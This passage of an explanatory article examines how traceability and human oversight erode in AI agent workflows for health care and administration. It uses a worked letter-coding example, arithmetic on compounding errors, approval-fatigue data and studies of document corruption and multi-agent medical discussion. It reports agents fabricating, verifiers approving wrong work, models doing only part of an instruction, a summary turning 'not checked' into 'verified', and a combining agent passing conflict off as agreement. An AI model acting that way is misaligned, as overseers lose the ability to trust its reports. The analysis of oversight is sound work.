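# Loss of traceability in autonomous and supervised AI workflows in health care and administration

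## How AI workflows are supervised and what traceability means

An AI workflow is a series of steps that an AI system carries out, each using the results of earlier steps. Hospitals, insurers and public agencies use these workflows to handle letters, appointments, claims and applications. Many of these workflows rely on an agent, an AI system that chooses and carries out steps itself, using software tools such as a database search or a booking system.

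Traceability is the ability to follow a result back through each step to its sources, and to follow an error forward to everything it affected. An organisation loses traceability when nobody looks at the intermediate steps and no record links one step's output to the next step's input.

### A letter in six steps

An invented example shows the parts. A cardiology clinic writes to a general practice about a patient. The letter reports high blood pressure and a new drug for it, and mentions that the patient's mother had type 2 diabetes. At the practice an AI system

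1. reads the letter,
2. extracts the diagnoses and drugs,
3. assigns a clinical code to each (the standard identifier that record systems use for a diagnosis or a drug),
4. writes the codes to the patient's record,
5. books the recalls and referrals that follow from them, and
6. messages the patient and files a claim for payment.

A member of staff switches the system on in the morning and signs off the day's batch, say 120 letters, in the evening.

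Suppose step 2 drops the words about the mother and lists type 2 diabetes among the patient's own diagnoses. Step 3 assigns the correct code for type 2 diabetes, step 4 saves it, step 5 books the yearly eye screening for people with diabetes, and step 6 sends the invitation and claims the fee for diabetes care. Steps 3 to 6 all work correctly on the input they receive. That evening, the batch list shows a letter filed, two diagnoses coded, a recall booked and a message sent, so the entry looks much like the other 119.

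Actual practices may automate less than this. Chiddingfold Surgery's *Clinical Letter Processing With AI* (2026), a notice to patients dated 18 June, describes something close to the first three steps. The system processes hospital letters and suggests codes, and trained staff review every code and update.

### Where such workflows run in 2026

Health systems use agents mostly in administration. By February 2026, the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review had gathered statements from executives at four US health systems. Intermountain Health, which has 33 hospitals, reported that an agent had sorted more than 150,000 IT incidents in five months. Other agents there cancel, reschedule and confirm appointments, or compare clinical documentation with insurers' requirements. Eric Shelley of Northwestern Medicine said that high-stakes clinical workflows were "still in the first inning", and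 that his organisation's early successes were in administration, documentation support and coding, where it could accept some errors. Jane Moran of Mass General Brigham said that her organisation had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. HonorHealth used agents for follow-up after discharge and testing before surgery, but had not yet extended them to other departments.

Administration and care are harder to separate than these statements suggest. Coding counts as administration, but in the letter example a wrong code adds a disease to the record that the next doctor reads.

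Surveys differ widely on how common live agents are. In research by Microsoft and the Health Management Academy, summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *43% of healthcare leaders piloting agentic AI*, 43% of respondents were piloting or testing agents and 3% had them in live workflows. Black Book Research's November press release, *Healthcare Leaders Identify Priorities for Agentic AI Adoption in 2027-2028* (2026), reports that 52.7% of 182 US operators had at least one live agentic workflow. Black Book hand-picked its panel and warns that the findings are not national adoption rates, so the gap between the surveys is poor evidence of growth. In the same panel, 87.4% rated auditability and the traceability of actions as very important or critical in choosing a vendor, but only 36.8% thought their organisation very or fully ready to govern AI that acts within set policies while people handle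 the exceptions.

Some uses are closer to clinical decisions. NHS Surrey and Sussex describes an AI tool in the NHS App that directs patients to care after they state what they need. Utah lets AI models refill prescriptions, and *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) cites the programme as a sign of the demand for automation.

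### Forms of supervision

A workflow is supervised if the organisation assigns a person to review its outputs or actions, before or after they take effect. It is fully autonomous if its actions take effect without a person's approval. A workflow can be both, as when a clerk reviews on Tuesday what the system did on its own on Monday. For the letter example, it is more useful to ask what has already happened by the time a person looks than to ask which category applies.

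| Form of supervision | What the staff do | What has happened before they look |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Confirm every code, booking, message and claim | The system has read, extracted and coded, but has changed nothing outside itself |
| Review after the action | Check every letter's results in the evening | The record has changed and the patient may have read the message |
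| Sampling | Check 6 of the 120 letters | The same, and nobody will look at the other 114 |
| None | Handle only the cases that the system passes to them | Everything |

Poursoltan and colleagues have names for most of these rows. "Human-in-the-loop" means that staff review an output and decide whether and how to use it. "Human-on-the-loop" means that the system acts first and staff later review either the cases it flags or a selection of cases. In an "automated" set-up, the system does the task at scale and relies on escalation, which means handing a case to a person. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, lists sensitive data, an irreversible operation, and confidence below a threshold as typical triggers for escalation. A confidence threshold would help with the diabetes error only if the model's confidence was low when it left out the mother.

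In *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, Dinc and Ardic (2026) stress the difference between recommending an action and executing it, and call for explicit human approval of high-impact actions. The letter workflow moves from recommending to executing at step 4. A mistake that was only a bad suggestion before that step then becomes part of the patient's record, and other people and programs will act on it.

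Timing also determines whether the person can change the result. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that "human in the loop" can mean setting the goal, approving a plan, confirming a transaction, watching, intervening, inspecting the final product or investigating an incident, and that the person sees different information in each role. If the agent asks after it has already done something irreversible, the paper counts the question as notification, not control. By that test, the evening sign-off gives staff control over the eye screening, which they can still cancel, but not over the message, which has already been sent.

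*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls it impossible for people to approve each action in long and complex chains. It recommends human decisions at defined points, which the organisation chooses based on the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. The practice might, for example, approve each new diagnosis individually but check only a sample of address changes.

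### How supervision shrinks without a change of policy

In start-and-end checking, a person sets the task and sees the final result, but none of the steps between. An organisation can end up working this way without deciding to. Suppose the practice's written policy is that staff review every letter. In the first week, a clerk opens each letter and compares it with the proposed codes. By the third month, she reads the system's summary and opens the letter only if something looks odd. Later, the practice lets the system file routine letters without asking. By the end of the year, she scrolls through a list and presses a button, although the written policy hasn't changed.

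The best figures on this drift come from programming. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of drift, since most commands are harmless, but users' settings are stronger evidence. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that allows certain commands to run without a request, and the share was rising by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses the requests altogether.

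Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one approval request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. They worked in a test environment with no project of their own at stake, so the rates may not carry over to a clinic. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check. However, when the agent asked users to approve a whole plan, they rejected it 39% of the time, which suggests that they do not approve everything automatically.

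Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call the decline "approval fatigue" and argue that the way agents are designed causes it. Agents generate intermediate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully read them, and the user has to judge each one while trying to get a job done. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, adds to the problem.

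Human review does not always decline measurably over time. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) covers software that drafts clinical notes from consultations at a Swedish health care provider. The share of drafts without any recorded edit was 42.4% in each clinician's first two months and 41.2% afterwards. (For the whole period the paper reports about 42%, although its counts, 138,196 of 376,596 notes, come to 37%.) Clinicians there must observe a review period before they transfer a note, and managers can monitor how much they edit, which may explain why the share barely changed. But the data do not separate drafts that clinicians accepted unchanged from those they discarded or corrected later in the record system. Some of the researchers have ties to the vendor.

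Poursoltan and colleagues note that few edits can mean an accurate model or too little scrutiny. This ambiguity matters because organisations may loosen supervision when they see few edits. The Singapore document endorses relaxing approval once an agent has demonstrated reliability, which is reasonable if the demonstration is sound. But a practice that moves from approval to sampling because its staff hardly ever correct the system may be mistaking their inattention for accuracy. To find out, someone would have to check a set of letters independently. They would also have to check the staff's answers, because in one study that Poursoltan and colleagues cite, human error accounted for nearly half of the disagreements between an AI system and the people abstracting hospital quality measures.

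### Traceability in both directions

In the letter example, tracing backward starts with the invitation on the patient's phone, then goes to the booking, the code behind the booking, the line in step 2's output that received the code, and finally the sentence in the letter. That sentence mentions the mother, who is missing from the later records, so the error is plain.

Tracing forward means starting from the wrong code and looking for everything that used it. In steps 5 and 6, these are the recall, the message and the claim. The code may also have reached a referral letter that copied the list of diagnoses, or an insurer's file. Deleting the code from the record does not correct any of these.

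A case in London resembled the invented one, and neither the backward nor the forward trace could be completed. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, describes a healthy man in his mid-twenties who was invited to diabetic eye screening. He happened to have a blood test the next day, and the nurse questioned the diagnosis and looked through his record with him. They found a summary that Annie, an AI tool made by Anima Health, had generated around the time he went to hospital with tonsillitis. It listed type 2 diabetes, likely angina and a set of drugs, and gave the sender as "Health Hospital" in "Health City". The practice required a person to review each document before filing it. According to an NHS representative, the reviewer had noticed the mistake but got distracted and saved the original version. The backward trace stopped at the tool because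 Anima did not answer questions about where the diagnoses came from. For the forward trace, Nolan could only presume that the summary had led to the invitation.

Tracing an error back to the letter may not be enough, because AI may have helped write the letter too. Chelsea and Westminster Hospitals have used an AI tool to help write discharge letters since August 2025, and Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* reports plans for a national rollout. If a practice's system misreads a letter that a hospital's system drafted from hospital records, anyone tracing the error has to follow it from the practice's software into the hospital's.

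A workflow can also use forward traceability before harm occurs. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes that when one action is waiting for human approval, the system should suspend only the actions that depend on its output and let the others proceed. If the diabetes code were on hold, the system would delay the eye screening and the claim for it but still enter the blood pressure drug in the record. The system can do this only if it tracks which actions depend on which.

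Three related terms are narrower than traceability, though writers sometimes don't distinguish them from it. Dinc and Ardic, for example, list "auditability and traceability" as a single consideration.

**Provenance** is the record of where a piece of information came from and who or what changed it. The provenance entry for the false diabetes code could correctly name the cardiology letter, the date and the AI system without showing which sentence the code came from or what has since been based on it.

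**Explainability** concerns why a model produced an output. The practice can trace the error to step 2 without knowing why the model dropped the mother. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026), Basile Njei of the Yale School of Medicine says clinicians should be open to results that are reproducible but not yet explainable. An explanation can also mislead. A reasoning trace, the text in which a model sets out its reasoning, may not match what produced the answer, and Mitchell and colleagues count this among the obstacles to oversight.

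An **audit log** is a time-ordered record of what users and systems did. It might show the time of all six steps to the second without recording which extracted line led to which code.

### Silent errors and systemic errors

A silent error triggers no alarm and leaves the output looking normal. A systemic error is the same error repeated across many cases because of a shared cause, such as a rule, a model or a setting. Either can occur without the other.

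The misreading of the mother's diabetes in one oddly worded letter is a silent error because the resulting code and booking are both valid. It is not systemic, because nothing else in the batch has gone wrong. An error can also be systemic without being silent. If an insurer retires a billing code overnight and the system keeps using it, the insurer rejects every claim with that code the next morning, and the office knows about the problem by lunch.

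The combination is worse. Suppose a model update makes step 2 treat every mention of "family history of diabetes" as the patient's own diagnosis. Each record looks normal by itself, and comparing records does not reveal the error, because step 2 makes the same mistake with every letter that contains the phrase.

An error that is visible at one step in the chain can also become silent at a later one. Any reader of the London patient's summary could see "Health City", and by the NHS account a reviewer did notice that the summary was wrong. An eye screening invitation contains no such clue. Other errors look normal from the start. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports a warning from Healthwatch England, the patient watchdog, about tools that write up consultations. One tool had replaced a prescribed drug with another of a similar name,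 an entry that looks plausible to anyone who does not know what the doctor prescribed. Healthwatch England found that patients are often the ones who notice the errors.

Systemic errors in health records predate these tools. In *The NHS's digital blind spot*, Grimes and Oskrochi (2025) describe a code-mapping fault in QRisk2, a heart and stroke risk calculator, that affected 270,000 people, and a failure in the national breast screening system that affected 122,000. In 2018, an error involving Docman, software that handles documents for general practices, left thousands of documents needing manual review. Grimes and Oskrochi think that error may have caused undetected harm.

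## Why a check at the end misses errors made in the middle

A final check misses errors made in the middle of a workflow partly because they can arise at so many points, and partly because the reviewer has little to compare the result with. The letter example is small enough to quantify both effects, using illustrative rather than measured rates.

### Small error rates over six steps

If each of the six steps independently goes wrong in 1% of letters, the probability that all six go right is 0.99^6, or about 94.1%. At 120 letters a day, 10,000 letters take about 83 days, and roughly 585 of those letters would contain at least one error.

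For N steps that each fail with probability ε, the share of faulty cases is

1 − (1 − ε)^N

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives this formula by assuming that the steps fail independently and that the final answer is correct if and only if every step is. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) use the same formula as a baseline in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. They note that with 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a run with no errors falls below one half at 69 steps.

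Now add checks. A check's catch rate is the share of the errors present that it detects.

| Checks | Catch rate | Faulty letters that pass, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 585 |
| One at the end | 60% | 234 |
| One after every step | 60% | 238 |
| One at the end, with key evidence missing | 30% | 410 |
| One after every step, with the source at hand | 80% | 119 |
| One at the end, with the source at hand | 80% | 117 |

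Six step checks do slightly worse than one end check of the same quality, because about 15 of the letters contain more than one error. The end reviewer can stop such a letter by rejecting it once, whereas the step checks have to catch every error in it. The calculation assumes that each step check compares a step's output only with that step's input. If the check after step 2 misses the diabetes error, the check after step 3 passes the code for type 2 diabetes because it matches the input to step 3.

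The difference comes from the catch rate, which depends on what the checker can see. To find the mother's diabetes in the wrong place, a checker has to compare the extracted diagnoses with the cardiology letter, which someone who sees only the evening list can't do. By this arithmetic, an end reviewer who opened every letter would do as well as the step checks, but she would be redoing the day's work in the evening, after the patient had read the message. A check straight after step 2 can stop the error before step 4 writes it to the record.

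### How the evidence disappears

For some errors, the catch rate of an end check is effectively zero, which makes the fall from 60% to 30% plausible. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 letters report a new diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, and another 500 mention only a relative's diabetes. Step 2 misreads 1% of the letters about relatives as new diagnoses. The evening lists then contain 505 entries for new diabetes that all look the same, although 5 are wrong.

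Each entry is equally likely to appear after a misreading and after a correct reading, so by Bayes' rule, seeing it should not change the reviewer's estimate of the chance that it is wrong. That chance is about 1% both before and after she looks. She can accept all 505 entries and let 5 errors through, or reject them all and lose 500 correct diagnoses. To find the errors, she needs to consult the letter or the patient, since training or more time with the list won't help.

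Every step in the example discards something. Extraction drops the sentence, coding drops the wording, and the batch list drops most of what remains. These losses make the list short enough to read, but they can also change the meaning of what is left. Wang and colleagues describe a summary that turns "not checked" into "verified". They also point out that a program can confirm that a stored item is intact without establishing that it is true. The false diabetes code, for example, would pass any test for missing or corrupted data.

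The intermediate steps may be just as hard to inspect. Guan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NormCode*, describe a ten-step chain in which step 7 gives an unexpected result. In many agent frameworks, developers can't easily find out what step 7 received, because the software assembles each step's input without showing it to them. They propose a language in which every step declares its inputs and the system stores every intermediate result. They demonstrate it on an addition task and the language's own compiler, so how well it handles material such as clinical letters is not yet known.

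In failed runs of AI agents, too, many kinds of fault can lead to the same failed check. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to trace 95 failed runs back to the earliest fault that led to the failure. In 44 of the runs, a verifier had approved something wrong. The faults behind these approvals were 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, 6 corrupted handoffs, 4 misread observations and 2 defective task descriptions, so knowing that the verifier had failed didn't show what it should have checked.

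The study also found that in 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. Agents acted on it in only 7 of those runs. The sample overstates how often agents ignore such evidence, because it excludes runs in which an agent used the evidence and went on to succeed. No person independently annotated the runs to check the model's labels. Still, if the evidence usually exists, the practical problem is getting it to whoever does the checking. At the practice, for example, the cardiology letter is still on file when the clerk reads the evening list.

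### Bainbridge and Reason on supervising automated systems

Psychologists described the end reviewer's position decades before language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote mainly about operators of industrial process plants. She argued that designers often regard the operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can, leaving the operator to watch the machine and do whatever the designers could not automate.

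Bainbridge thought people could not do this monitoring. She cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. A classic remedy is to make operators keep a log, but people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". A clerk can likewise sign off 120 entries without taking in any of them.

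Bainbridge also saw a problem with the operator's authority, and called the job of monitoring the computer "an impossible task". The plant installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person. The operator can't check in real time that it follows its rules, and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is unclear whose decision should stand when the operator and the computer disagree.

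Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to the practice. Unlike a chemical process, a letter doesn't change while someone reads it, and she thought that people without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers. The clerk could reopen every letter, but at three minutes each, 120 letters would take six hours, much of the work the system was meant to save.

Two of Bainbridge's other observations fit more closely. The first is that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it, so that the readings look steady until the problem is beyond control. In the letter workflow, the later steps hide the misreading by turning it into a valid code and a routine booking. Bainbridge advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously". She also anticipated the loss of traceability. An operator who disagrees with the computer can trace back through its decisions to find where the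 disagreement begins only if it decides by methods and at a pace that the operator can follow.

She also worried about skills, because the automated plants of her time depended on former manual operators whose successors would lack their experience. Similarly, a clerk who coded letters by hand for ten years knows how cardiologists write about family history, but a replacement who has only seen proposed codes may not know this.

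Bainbridge wrote about the operator, while Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, focused more on people who had acted long before. In his terms, an active failure is an error or violation with an immediate effect, usually by someone on the front line. A latent failure is an earlier decision or action whose harm stays dormant until something local triggers it. He cited an analysis that identified 387 root causes of 180 events reported by the nuclear power industry in 1983 and 1984. Operators had initiated only about 8% of those causes. Reason later applied the distinction to health care in *Understanding adverse events* (1995).

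In the London case, the reviewer who noticed the false summary but saved the wrong version committed an active failure. The clerk in such a workflow might also inherit latent failures, such as an instruction that doesn't distinguish patients from relatives, a batch list without links to the letters, or a rota that leaves no time to open them.

Reason observed that elaborate layers of defence make a system opaque to the people who run it. In Reason (2000), he pictured these layers as having holes, with an accident usually possible only when the holes in many layers briefly line up. He had earlier compared latent failures to dormant pathogens, but he acknowledged that this comparison was "far from being a workable theory" and would have little value if investigators could identify latent failures only in hindsight.

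### One cause, many identical errors

Multiple checks work best when they miss different errors. Suppose two checks each miss 40% of faulty letters. If their misses are independent, 16% of faulty letters get past both, or about 94 of the 585. If they miss the same letters, the second check catches nothing new and 234 get through.

A shared cause can line the holes up permanently. After the faulty model update from the earlier example, step 2 misreads all 500 letters that mention a relative's diabetes instead of 5. The lists now contain 1,000 entries for new diabetes, half of them wrong. Someone who tracks the totals could notice the jump from 505 to 1,000. But if the fault has been there since the system's first day, the total has always been 1,000, so there is no jump to notice.

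Reason distinguished types of failure from tokens, the individual failures that each type produces. Correcting 500 records one at a time deals with tokens, while repairing step 2 deals with the type. Even after the repair, the practice still has to find the records that step 2 has already changed.

One common proposal is to run the AI several times and take a majority vote. If five runs each have an independent 1% chance of error, three or more will be wrong on the same letter about once in 100,000 letters. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) relies on this independence and justifies it by varying the random seeds and sampling settings between runs, though it also analyses cases where the runs are not fully independent. A new seed changes which words the model happens to pick, but if an update makes the model misread every mention of a relative, all five runs would agree on the wrong diagnosis.

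Using different models helps less than one might hope because their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied AI models that judge the output of other systems. Across ten judges, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, and the ten together gave about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for the effective number of independent judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ the correlation, gives the same result. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation any number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. If the misses of the two 60% checks were correlated at 0.21, about 123 faulty letters would get through, compared with 94 if the misses were independent.

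Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated between models that are individually accurate, and between models that share a developer or base architecture. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models and another kind of AI judge tend to err in the same places, even with the vendors' higher-tier models. That study covers only two judges of the other kind and can't separate shared training from other explanations, such as conventions not written in the scoring instructions.

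When many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that it can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. Under certain conditions, each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two hires are worse on average than if both firms had made their own rankings. If both use the algorithm, the second firm takes the next name on the same list, whereas making its own ranking would mean assessing the candidates again.

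Patients' letters don't compete with each other as job candidates do, so the theorem does not carry over directly, but an independent second look is still valuable. In the example, 119 faulty letters get past the 80% step checks. A further reviewer who independently catches only 30% of these reduces the number to 84. A copy of the step checker that misses the same errors leaves it at 119.

Shared components can also concentrate errors on the same people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) found on fairness benchmarks that when decision-makers share training data, the same individuals more often get bad outcomes from all of them. If doctors tend to phrase a patient's history unusually, the hospital's, the practice's and the insurer's systems might all misread it.

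In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that critics have overstated the danger. They say monoculture need not leave more people without work, because the number of jobs stays the same. The number of false diagnoses in medical records isn't fixed in this way, so one shared fault can add any number of them. They also argue, more relevantly here, that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when every outcome depends on a single algorithm. At the practice, one repair to step 2 would stop all the new errors, but someone would first have to notice the existing ones.

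### What changes when errors are not independent

The main objection to the figure of 585 is that real errors are not independent and agents sometimes correct their own. Wang and colleagues themselves warn that the true rate can be well above or below what the formula gives, depending on how the errors are related.

Some letters are harder to process than others. Suppose a tenth of them are badly worded, and each step fails on these 10% of the time and never on the rest. The average error rate is still 1% per step, but only about 469 letters in 10,000 are faulty, because some letters contain several errors. The formula therefore overestimates the number of faulty letters. The assumed catch rates may also be too high, because wording that causes errors in the system can also confuse the reviewer.

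Experiments on agents suggest that errors can cause further errors. If the 1% rate applies only to letters that are still correct, and rises after the first error, the number of faulty letters remains 585, because a letter counts as faulty from its first error. But the damage in each faulty letter grows, which may make someone more likely to notice it.

The formula overstates failures when some step errors don't affect the result. Some tasks also allow far lower error rates. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that completed a run so long that, by the formula, a 50% chance of success would require fewer than one error in 1.4 million steps. It attributes this to splitting up the task, detecting errors locally and voting. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the correct move is known at every step, unlike the steps in writing a cardiology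 letter.

Self-correction is the strongest reason to expect fewer faulty cases. Wang and colleagues illustrate its effect with a simple model. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If contaminated runs also have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive.

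Real agents often recover from their errors. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors by agents on web and desktop tasks and found that the agents resolved 725 without outside help. They resolved about 55% of the errors on desktop tasks and 33% of those on web tasks. In one example, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It recognised the mistake one step later and then reopened the airline's site.

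The agent could detect that error because the screen did not show what it expected. The record system gives no such signal when it saves a valid code for the wrong person's diabetes. If agents mostly fix the errors they can see, the remaining errors will also be harder for a reviewer to see. Suppose self-correction halves the error rate per step, reducing the number of faulty letters from 585 to 296 in 10,000. If the end reviewer's catch rate also falls from 60% to 30% because most of the remaining errors give no signal, she misses 207 faulty letters, compared with 234 before.

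## Experiments on how errors travel through AI workflows

The error rates in the letter example were assumptions. Experiments can measure such rates because researchers know the correct result and can compare each stage with it. Recent experiments have done this for repeated document edits, discussions among several agents, actions on a patient's behalf, and diagnosis as evidence arrives.

### Documents that should come back unchanged

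*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how much of a document survives a long series of edits. Its benchmark, a standard set of test tasks called DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional domains, from accounting and recipes to crystallography and music notation. It uses real documents of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The model also receives 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that it doesn't need.

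Every edit comes with a second instruction that reverses it. In one task, the model splits an organisation's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so the researchers can compare the ledger before and after instead of using an answer key. Ten of these round trips make 20 interactions. Each interaction is a new session in which the model receives only the current files and the new instruction, so an error can reach later sessions only through the files. An error can reach step 5 of the letter workflow in the same way, through the patient's record.

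A program written for each domain compares the returned document with the original. For a recipe, it extracts the ingredients, steps and tips. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it. A document that comes back intact scores 100.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with at least one large failure by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
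| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

The 19 models lost half of the content on average, and the best three lost about a quarter. A short test would have predicted these results poorly. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two interactions but 16 points apart after 20. In runs of 100 interactions with a few models, the losses slowed but did not stop, and GPT 5.4's score fell below 60.

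In most round trips, a model returns the document almost perfectly, and then in one it loses 10 to 30 points or more, although the averages make the loss look gradual. Laban and colleagues call a drop of at least 10 points a critical failure, and these failures account for about 80% of the total loss. The stronger models make small errors about as often as the others, but their critical failures come later and less often. Someone who inspected one round trip at random would therefore usually see good work, which is a problem for an organisation that supervises by sampling.

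The failures also cluster. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a critical failure in 6.5% of first round trips, and GPT 5.4 in 13.9%. If every round trip carried the same independent risk, the compounding formula would give at least one such failure in 49% and 78% of runs, but the actual shares were 38% and 55%. Some documents are probably harder than others, like the badly worded letters in the earlier example. Tasks also repeat within a run, and a model that has managed a task once may well manage it again.

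### Missing content and altered content

The researchers separated two kinds of damage by counting the elements in each document, such as the ingredients in a recipe, before and after a round trip. They classed a fall in the count as deletion and the remaining loss as corruption, where the content is present but wrong. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly corrupted it.

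Corruption is harder to notice than deletion. If a patient's record goes from eleven diagnoses to nine, a clerk or a simple program can detect the loss by counting. Counting won't reveal the error if the record still has eleven diagnoses but one of them belongs to the patient's mother. As models improve, completeness checks will probably catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

The results varied greatly by domain. With Python code, 17 of the 19 models lost almost nothing over 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached a score of 98 in only 11 of the 52 domains. Laban and colleagues warn users not to assume that a model reliable in one domain is reliable in another. That warning applies to organisations that trust agents because of their software teams' experience.

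Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four did worse with the tools than without them, by 6 points on average, and GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3. An agent with such tools can search and replace a single entry without rewriting the whole file, but the models often rewrote whole files anyway. The tool calls also gave them two to five times as much text to read. The researchers describe their set-up as basic, so a commercial agent with better tools might do better than the model alone.

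Removing the unneeded files raised GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after two interactions and by 6.3 points after 20, so a brief trial of a workflow could easily miss the effect.

The researchers also tested whether an AI judge could replace their comparison programs. GPT 5.4 compared a sample of nearly 10,000 returned documents with the originals and rated how closely they matched. The rank correlation between its ratings and the programs' scores was 0.63. It was 0.47 for documents similar in length to the originals, where missing text does not reveal the damage. AI judges tended to overrate damaged documents that still looked like the original. The programs are also imperfect, which may explain some of the disagreement. The result is still a reason for caution about using a second model as an intermediate check, particularly for altered content.

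The scores may be too high, because a model that makes an easier edit than the one requested has less to reverse. An AI judge found that models carried out only part of the instruction in 16.7% of the steps it examined. The scores will also soon be out of date. The result after 20 interactions rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4, so later models may lose considerably less.

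### When agents hand work to each other

Unlike DELEGATE-52, in which one model works alone, *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examines systems in which several agents discuss a medical case. Each agent has a role, such as radiologist or surgeon, and the system combines their views into one answer. The study tested six such systems on six sets of medical questions, three of them with images, using four language model set-ups for each kind of question, for a total of 14,400 cases.

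The MedAgentAudit method adds a separate AI auditor that reads the agents' messages without intervening. It looks for ten types of failure, which the researchers had identified by reading 720 earlier logs. Three medical experts reviewed 400 of the auditor's decisions. By majority vote, they rejected 48 of the 200 failures it had flagged and found failures in 6 of the 200 cases it had passed. The rates that follow are therefore approximate.

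In 16.6% of cases, an agent stated something that the text or image did not support. Agents usually made these errors at the first reading, and the errors often remained in later rounds. In one case, an agent chose the correct answer about a pathology image but mistook the specimen's label for a surgical clamp and the scene for an operation. The later discussion built on this description, and the agents unanimously chose a wrong answer. Checking only the first agent's answer would have missed the error, which was in the description it passed on.

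More discussion seldom corrected such errors. In 98.4% of cases, at least one agent repeated its initial view instead of going back to the source. In 28.8%, the system favoured a view because of the role of the agent that held it, and in 5.1% it dropped a correct minority view. Many of the systems were less accurate than a single model, especially where that model was strong.

Agreement among the agents could also be false. In one case, three agents chose the same answer about a cancer's stage but relied on incompatible rules about lymph nodes. The agent that combined their views described the conflict as a difference in terminology, so anyone reading the final answer would have seen three specialists in agreement.

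The previous section gave shared training as a reason several models make poor independent checks. According to MedAgentAudit, agents that read each other's messages can also pick up the same error from a single source. Even models with entirely different training would not be independent if they all worked from the same false description. To act as an independent check, an agent has to look at the case before it reads what the others have written.

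Zhu and colleagues think that many of the consequential errors arise at handoffs. When one agent passes a claim to another, the claim's provenance becomes harder to see, and the second agent may respond to the discussion instead of the evidence. They base this on their interpretation of the logs and did not measure how often provenance disappears. In the letter example, provenance is lost when step 2 passes on the diagnosis without the sentence about the mother.

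A change of file format can also affect the next step, even if the content stays the same. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, gave four AI document workflows the same material in four formats and found that decisions differed between formats in about 41% of instances. In one example, GPT-4o was asked which of two patients needed care first. It considered a leg fracture and assigned both patients equal priority when the content came as a plain text file. When the same content came as a table, it put one patient first and cited the patients' jobs.

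In about 9% of instances, the format changed the evidence that the system cited but not its decision, so comparing decisions alone would have missed the change. Part of the 41% may be due to chance, because decisions also varied between repeated runs. The researchers varied the files that users upload, not those that pass between steps, but many workflows also convert text into tables or structured records between steps, as the letter workflow does in step 2.

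### Actions that never happened

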